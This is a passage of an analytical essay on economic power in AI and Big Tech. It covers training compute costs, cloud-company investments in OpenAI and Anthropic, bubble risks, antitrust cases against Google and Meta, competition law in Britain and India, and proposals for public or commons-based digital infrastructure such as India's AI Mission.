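The prediction that there would be more entrants has proved the most accurate. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists how many hours of chip time several models took to train. The hours are only roughly comparable because the chips differ.

| Model | How its developers made it | GPU hours | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | from scratch | 30.84 million | *Rethinking LLM Advancement* |
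| Apertus-70B | from scratch | about 6 million | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | from scratch | 2.788 million | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| gpt-oss 120B (OpenAI) | from scratch | 2.1 million | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | adapted from Meta's Llama | about 76,000 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Gemma-SEA-LION-9B | adapted from Google's Gemma | 1,350 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |

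The smallest of these projects would cost $2,700 in compute at $2 an hour. Its developers could adapt a model for South-East Asian languages at that price because Google had already paid to train the original and published its parameters. Open-weight models make entry far cheaper, but entrants like this one depend on a larger company continuing to publish them.

Chinese companies now publish most of the top open-weight models. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading models, which are all American. In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI above Google's new Gemini 4 Neon (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

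DeepSeek's success did not end the big spenders' lead, and CSIS gives a reason based on estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute about three times as effective each year, so a model that costs $60 million to train now should cost about $20 million next year. But leading developers also use 4.6 times as much compute each year. After a year, a company that buys no new chips therefore has 3 times as much effective compute as before, while a leader has 3 × 4.6 = 13.8 times as much. Abilities grow much more slowly than compute, which helps explain why the followers are months rather than decades behind.

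The cost of matching last year's best model is falling, while the cost of building this year's is rising. Amodei said in 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected that to rise to $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Purkayastha is right about companies that don't need the newest models, since older levels of ability are enough for many uses, but he is wrong about the frontier, where size still matters a great deal.

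This gives the leading firms more power if customers will pay extra for the best model. Purkayastha doubts that large language models understand anything, and he regards human-level AI as hype that keeps investors paying. His doubt has been harder to defend since AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Customers with difficult work have good reason to want the strongest system.

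Data is a smaller obstacle than compute, at least for the first stage of training. Pieter Verdegem argues in *Dismantling AI capitalism* (2022) that concentrated data, talent and compute lead to monopoly and "enclosure", a word Purkayastha would recognise. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost as many as the roughly 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3, and CSIS found no sign that DeepSeek had access to uniquely important data. Private data could matter more from now on, because developers have already used much of the public internet. Meta can train on public Facebook and Instagram posts without asking another company for them.

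### New giants on old clouds

OpenAI and Anthropic began outside the companies that Purkayastha criticised in 2019 but could not have grown without them. Both needed more computing power than they could buy, so they formed partnerships with cloud companies, which rent it out over the internet. The most detailed account of these partnerships is a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published in January 2025. By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

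The AI developers had to spend a large part of this money on their investor's cloud. To use invented numbers, suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion, and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on computing that costs the cloud company $2 billion to provide. The investor has spent a net $3 billion (4 − 3 + 2), holds a stake that nominally cost $4 billion, and reports $3 billion in sales. The FTC's staff identify this mechanism as a way for cloud companies to limit their losses.

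The investors also received shares and, in some cases, part of the developer's revenue, rights to be consulted, and technical and financial information that they could use to build competing products. Contracts and technical differences between clouds could make it expensive for the developer to switch.

The FTC's staff presented these as risks to watch and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025) records that he and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented from part of the decision to publish. The law firm Troutman, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), considers the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

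An investor can have influence without owning a majority or holding a board seat. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and other key staff, the engineers threatened to leave, and the board took him back. In *OpenAI drama, AI and Big Tech* (2023), Bappa Sinha, a colleague of Purkayastha who writes for the same weekly, treats the episode as proof that monopolies will not regulate themselves. The episode does show that Microsoft's offer had considerable influence, although the engineers' threat might have been enough by itself to bring Altman back.

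The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, makes the strongest case that the old companies win. Its *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that cloud owners profit whichever way the technology develops. If compute stays scarce, they control the supply. If models become efficient, the owners' costs fall, and they can sell AI to the customers they already have through Office, Google Search or Instagram. The institute points out that shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day Nvidia's fell after DeepSeek's release. Investors apparently thought that cheap models would help companies with large audiences, whereas Purkayastha saw a blow to Big Tech.

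Little could count against this argument, since both cheap and expensive compute confirm it. A better test is whether AI developers stay dependent on the cloud companies, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft was no longer exclusive by 2025, and the newsletter The Deep View reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was moving its cloud strategy beyond Microsoft. Anthropic has long had two cloud investors. It went public in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). A customer that large can make cloud providers compete for its business.

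Yet it still has to rent computing power from another company. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that might have offered an alternative, turned out to depend almost entirely on large customers such as Microsoft. AI has therefore created new giants without displacing the old ones, which earn money by supplying the new companies with computing power and owning shares in them. Some of that income is ordinary payment for chips, buildings and electricity, but some is rent in Purkayastha's sense. For example, under the terms that the AI Now Institute describes, Microsoft received 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, an amount that grows with OpenAI's sales regardless of the computing costs.

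India faces a similar dependence. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, the conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $210 billion for AI and data infrastructure, a third of what NBC News expected from the American giants. Reliance pledged $110 billion of this over seven years, according to ISAS's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The government had also announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve cloud customers worldwide from Indian data centres. The AI Now Institute (2026) observed before the summit that India was seeking strategic autonomy while relying on Big Tech for critical infrastructure.

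Purkayastha set a stricter standard for self-reliance in 2022. He wrote that it means developing technology and knowledge, and called support for local manufacturing alone "fake self-reliance". By that standard, a data centre in India that runs American software on American chips contributes little to self-reliance. Reliance's investment could contribute more, but another very large private company would control the new capacity.

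### If AI is a bubble

Sinha (2025), in *AI Bubble*, argues that the American build-out will end in a crash, though Purkayastha has been more cautious. Sinha accepts that AI will transform the economy but thinks the build-out's finances are unsound. Nvidia invests in AI developers that buy its chips, and cloud companies invest in developers that rent their computers, so the same money can make several companies look successful. Some companies also spread the cost of their servers over more years. A $30,000 server costs $10,000 a year over three years but $5,000 a year over six, which raises reported profit without bringing in any cash.

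Purkayastha's claim that AI companies have limited revenue is now outdated. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Purkayastha's worry about debt has held up better. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion in bonds in 2026, and the Bank of England warned that stress in one part of this market could spread, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

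Sinha also thinks Chinese open models could take much of the world market. He cites an investor's remark that nearly 80 per cent of AI startups seeking money from one large American fund were using these models. The remark is second-hand, and the figure may cover only startups that use open models, which would make it much weaker evidence for his view.

A crash would not necessarily disperse power. Purkayastha wrote in January 2026 that bubbles bankrupt many companies but can also create new monopolies, and he named Google, Facebook and Nvidia as products of the dot-com boom. Facebook is a poor example because it started in 2004, after the crash. Sinha expects that existing monopolies such as Google may be the only American winners. Google could keep paying for data centres with its advertising income, while a developer that relied on outside capital might have to sell itself. FTC staff found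 that at least some of the companies they studied had already recognised that a cloud company might buy its AI partner. Anthropic, at $1.75 trillion, is too expensive for almost any buyer, but a crash would lower its price.

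## Antitrust, public ownership and the commons as remedies

Purkayastha believes that governments gave up stronger laws against monopoly. He writes in his 2022 essay that the older laws treated monopoly itself as the problem. Under the competition laws that replaced them, a company may dominate a market unless the authorities can show that it harms the public or other companies. He calls this a much higher bar than the one the United States had to meet when it broke up Standard Oil and the telephone company AT&T.

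American officials and judges began to read the antitrust statutes differently, although the statutes stayed the same. Phenomenal World's *Breaking Up Google* (2024) dates the change to the late 1970s, when antitrust policy narrowed to protecting consumers from higher prices. That test is hard to apply to a search engine that is free to use. Standard Oil is a weaker precedent than Purkayastha suggests, because in 1911 the Supreme Court relied on how the company had treated its rivals as well as on its size.

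### The change in Britain and India

In Public Seminar, Purkayastha writes that Britain replaced its Monopolies and Mergers Commission with a weaker Competition Commission in 1999, and that India quickly copied this in 2002. The dates are right, but the British statutes don't support the contrast he draws. Under the Fair Trading Act 1973, a company with a quarter of a market could face an inquiry, but ministers could act only if the Commission found that the monopoly worked against the public interest. British law already required a finding of harm, although "public interest" covered more than harm to competition. The Competition Act 1998, which created the new Commission, was harsher on companies that broke the rules, because it banned the abuse of a dominant position and introduced fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover.

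India fits his description better. Its Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1969 applied to companies mainly based on the size of their assets, and the largest needed government approval to expand or merge. But India took the decisive step of dropping those controls in 1991, when it liberalised its economy, eight years before the British change. The Competition Act 2002 prohibits abusing a dominant position but not holding one.

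Europe has since moved partway back towards the approach Purkayastha prefers. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes duties on platforms above a certain size, without requiring proof that they have harmed anyone. Britain adopted a similar system in 2024 and applied it to Google's search business in October 2025.

### Fines and the Jio deals

Purkayastha compares Google's European fines to the licence fees that telecom companies pay for the airwaves. He argues that Google pays willingly because no fine can reverse the monopoly it has gained. He calls India's $21 million fine "paltry". Google took in that much every 43 minutes in 2021. Even the European Commission's €4.34 billion fine over Android came to about a week's revenue.

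Regulators usually pair a fine with an order to stop the conduct. The fine works like a licence fee, which buys permission to continue, only when that order fails or a court removes it.

Indian antitrust action against Google since Purkayastha wrote has only partly survived appeal. In October 2022 the Competition Commission of India fined Google 13.4 billion rupees over Android and 9.4 billion over its Play Store. An appeal tribunal upheld the Android fine in 2023 but cancelled four of the ten accompanying orders. It also held that the Commission must show the effects of a company's conduct on competition, which supports Purkayastha's complaint about proof of harm. In 2025 the tribunal cut the Play Store fine to about 2.2 billion rupees.

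The WhatsApp case comes closest to his licence fee. In November 2024 the Commission fined Meta 2.1 billion rupees for requiring WhatsApp users to let it share their data with Meta's other companies, and banned such sharing for advertising for five years. A year later the tribunal lifted the ban but kept the fine and other safeguards for users.

Purkayastha also argues that India's government and regulators sheltered Reliance Jio, the telecom company in Mukesh Ambani's Reliance group, and then "blessed" investments in it of $4.5 billion by Google and $5.7 billion by Facebook. He thinks the deals helped cement all three companies' monopolies. "Monopoly" is too strong a word for Jio, since Airtel remains a large rival. Google and Facebook also each bought less than 10 per cent of Jio.

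The charge of protection is harder to dismiss. Jio entered the market in 2016 with free calls and data, and Airtel complained that it was selling below cost to drive out rivals. The Competition Commission rejected the complaint in 2017 because Jio, as a newcomer, was not dominant. Vipra (2024), in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?*, describes platforms such as Uber using investors' money to undercut rivals, then raising prices once they have captured the market. A law against the abuse of dominance cannot stop this strategy until the company is already dominant. The Commission may simply have applied the law as written, so its decision doesn't prove favouritism.

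### Break-ups, utilities and commons

In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), Tim Wu proposes splitting the digital monopolies into smaller companies, as the United States did with its oil and telephone monopolies. Purkayastha reports the proposal but does not adopt it, having already objected that Wu does not look beyond private property. If Facebook were split up, the smaller companies would still sell advertisers access to their users.

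Purkayastha's position is closer to that of the Delhi Declaration, which the Just Net Coalition adopted at its founding in February 2014. He says the Declaration treats platforms as essential infrastructure that governments should either regulate as public utilities or own. A utility, such as an electricity company, must serve everyone on terms that a regulator sets.

The Declaration, which appears in the Just Net Coalition's *Who are we?*, is more cautious than Purkayastha's own essay, which calls for "public ownership of the public sphere". The Declaration demands utility regulation where a company's interests conflict with the public's, and says email, search and social networks should be available to everyone "as public goods". It also calls for publicly owned technical standards and public money for community-owned services, but it does not ask governments to take over Google or Facebook.

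The 2019 NewsClick essay also suggests that data may be part of a digital commons rather than a commodity or property. The most useful data records people's dealings with one another, so no individual can claim all of it. Much of the rest comes from sensors and cameras and belongs to towns and other collectives. The Declaration differs in part, stating that personal data must belong to individuals and social data to groups.

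If individuals owned their data, Facebook could acquire it from each of them through its terms of service. A commons would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide who may use the data and for what. Purkayastha wants the data to serve the public good and opposes handing Indians' data to Ambani instead of Google, but he does not say who would decide.

### What free software can and cannot free

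Free software is the most developed example of a digital commons. Some of its licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified program to publish the modified code. A company can therefore use the common code but cannot sell an improved version while keeping its code private.

Purkayastha concedes that Google and Facebook built their services with free software. They were not selling programs, so they did not need to own them. The GPL did little to restrain them, because it requires a company to share its modified code only if it distributes the program, not if it runs the program on its own servers. The stricter Affero GPL covers this case, but a rival with all of Google's code would still lack its users, data and data centres.

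Both companies also release their own tools and benefit when outsiders improve them. Phenomenal World gives the example of TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software. About a third of its contributors work outside Google, and its wide use leads other developers to build products that suit Google's technology. Cloud companies can benefit in a similar way from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, by hosting them and charging for the computing.

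In a 2014 statement to the governments of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the Just Net Coalition proposed that they fund free software alternatives for search, email, storage and cloud services, and offer them as public utilities. The coalition expected the cost to be modest because much of the code already existed.

Attracting users to a public social network would be harder than writing its code. Even with all of Facebook's features, it would open without anybody's friends on it. The open standards that the Declaration demands are a better remedy because they would let people on different networks exchange messages, as they do with email.

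### The American cases

In 2020 Purkayastha saw a "tectonic shift" in attitudes to Big Tech. The US government has since won two antitrust cases against Google and lost one against Meta, but it has not broken up either company.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying for exclusive default placement. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, puts the payment to Apple at about $20 billion in 2022. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop the payments. He worried about the companies that receive the money, and thought competition from AI might weaken Google anyway. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

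Both sides have appealed. State governments argue that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling itself. The Justice Department and Google have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

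In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had forced publishers to use its ad-selling software to get access to its exchange. Purkayastha's account of a "rigged" market lacked this kind of evidence. But in September 2026 Brinkema refused to order a sale of the exchange, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

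Google had warned that the exchange handles 55 million requests a second and had to keep working. The Justice Department replied that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Rijo's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reports that Brinkema also declined to make Google publish the code that runs its auctions. Publication would have let outsiders look for such manipulation without splitting the company. Google is appealing, and after the ruling the Justice Department left open the possibility that it would appeal too.

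Reason's *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) objects that a break-up would punish Google for building the best product. That fairly describes how Google first won in search, but it does not fit the advertising case, in which Brinkema found that publishers used Google's software because they needed the exchange, not because they thought the software was better. Vaheesan, whose institute supported the government in both cases, argues that the judges recognised the tools Google used against competition but let it keep them.

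In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved that Meta held a monopoly, because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The agency had hoped to force the sale of Instagram and WhatsApp, and it is asking an appeals court to revive the case. Meta replies that friends' posts make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If most of what people watch comes from strangers, having friends on a platform gives them less reason to stay.

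These cases suggest that proof of harm is not the main obstacle to breaking up monopolies. The government twice proved that Google had acted illegally but failed to get a break-up. Against Meta, it failed to prove a monopoly, so a law that made monopoly itself the offence would not have changed the result. Such a law might have helped against Google, but only if it also required judges to break up offenders.

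### If search is a natural monopoly

Phenomenal World rejects breaking up Google for a different reason. It argues that search is a *natural monopoly*, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of the web costs $10 billion a year however many people use it, and answering all searches costs another $4 billion. One company would spend $14 billion. Two companies that split the searches evenly would spend $12 billion each, or $24 billion together. Each would also have fewer searches to learn from, so its results might be worse.

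Mehta's order to share data addresses only part of this problem. Rivals can learn from Google's searches without taking its users, but they still have to pay for their own index and computers. The argument also applies poorly to advertising technology, where the government wanted to separate the exchange from the publishers' software, not to create several copies of each. Governments can combine Wu's remedy with utility regulation. After AT&T's break-up in 1984, for example, long-distance companies competed while local telephone companies remained regulated monopolies.

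Phenomenal World prefers regulating search as a utility, with maximum prices for advertisements and limits on the space they take up. Price caps would be awkward because Google auctions its advertising space. If several advertisers were willing to pay more than the cap for a position, Google would need another way to choose between them, and a regulator would have to supervise that choice too. Advertisers would pay less, but users would benefit only if Google showed fewer advertisements or collected less data.

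### Who would control a public platform

State ownership could put search and social media in the hands of a government that wants to censor them. Purkayastha has personal reasons to worry about this, since the Supreme Court held his arrest invalid. He says that asking Google and Facebook to police content is like asking wolves to guard sheep, but he also writes that the state should work with platforms to remove illegal posts. He does not discuss what would restrain a state that owned the platform.

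The Declaration goes further, allowing limits on speech and privacy only for strictly defined purposes, when they are necessary and proportionate and a court can review them. The coalition's 2014 statement adds that free software makes hidden surveillance tools difficult to install, because anyone can inspect the code. But inspecting the code cannot reveal what officials do with the records on their servers. The statement also expresses much more concern about American surveillance than about surveillance by the governments it was addressing.

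Vipra criticises the Indian government's tendency towards surveillance and does not consider DigiYatra, which uses facial recognition in airports, genuine public infrastructure. Vipra is more hopeful about UPI, the payment system that lets customers of different banks and apps pay one another. A consortium of banks owns the company that runs it, and the central bank oversees it.

No company can own the UPI payment network, but the apps that use it are concentrated, with PhonePe and Google Pay handling roughly four-fifths of UPI payments in 2025. Their position is still weaker than WhatsApp's, because someone who leaves Google Pay can still pay the same people through another app. UPI is also an example of public control without a ministry running the whole service.

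### Public AI on private machines

Purkayastha does not appear to have proposed a public alternative for AI specifically in his 2017 essay or the one on DeepSeek. The closest is the coalition's 2014 plan for public search and cloud services, which does not mention AI and which Purkayastha did not personally sign.

India has its own public scheme, the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. By February 2026 it offered researchers and startups more than 38,000 GPUs at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour, nearly a third of the global average price, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). It also offered 1,050 TPUs, another kind of AI chip.

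At that price, the 2.788 million GPU hours that DeepSeek used to train V3 would cost about 181 million rupees, or $2 million. India's 38,000 chips are spread across several companies' data centres and serve many users at once, so they cannot all work together as well as DeepSeek's did. If they could, the training would take about three days, which suggests that India no longer lacks the chips for a model of that size.

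Most of this capacity belongs to private companies, and the government subsidises access to it. The first suppliers, chosen in January 2025, included Yotta, Tata Communications and Jio. The scheme therefore avoids renting mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it pays Jio, in which Google and Meta hold stakes. It also depends on foreign chips, including TPUs designed by Google.

Public ownership would cost far more. Google alone is spending $15 billion on an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, more than 12 times the Mission's five-year budget. Rahman contrasts $109.1 billion of private AI investment in 2024 with $5.3 billion of public spending, but argues that public infrastructure can grow gradually without covering everything from chips to applications. India already has some public infrastructure to build on, including supercomputers at public universities and the government's cloud, MeghRaj.

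In 2024, Vipra argued that India should wait for evidence that generative AI was useful before committing public money. That doubt now looks mistaken, but Vipra also proposed funding research into different kinds of AI and hardware, which remains a plausible way to reduce dependence on Nvidia.

India could also require the developers it subsidizes to publish their models. The Mission has selected 12 developers to build Indian models, but cheap computing does not by itself make the results public. Publishing the models would give taxpayers a commons in return for their money, which is what Purkayastha wants from publicly funded drug research.
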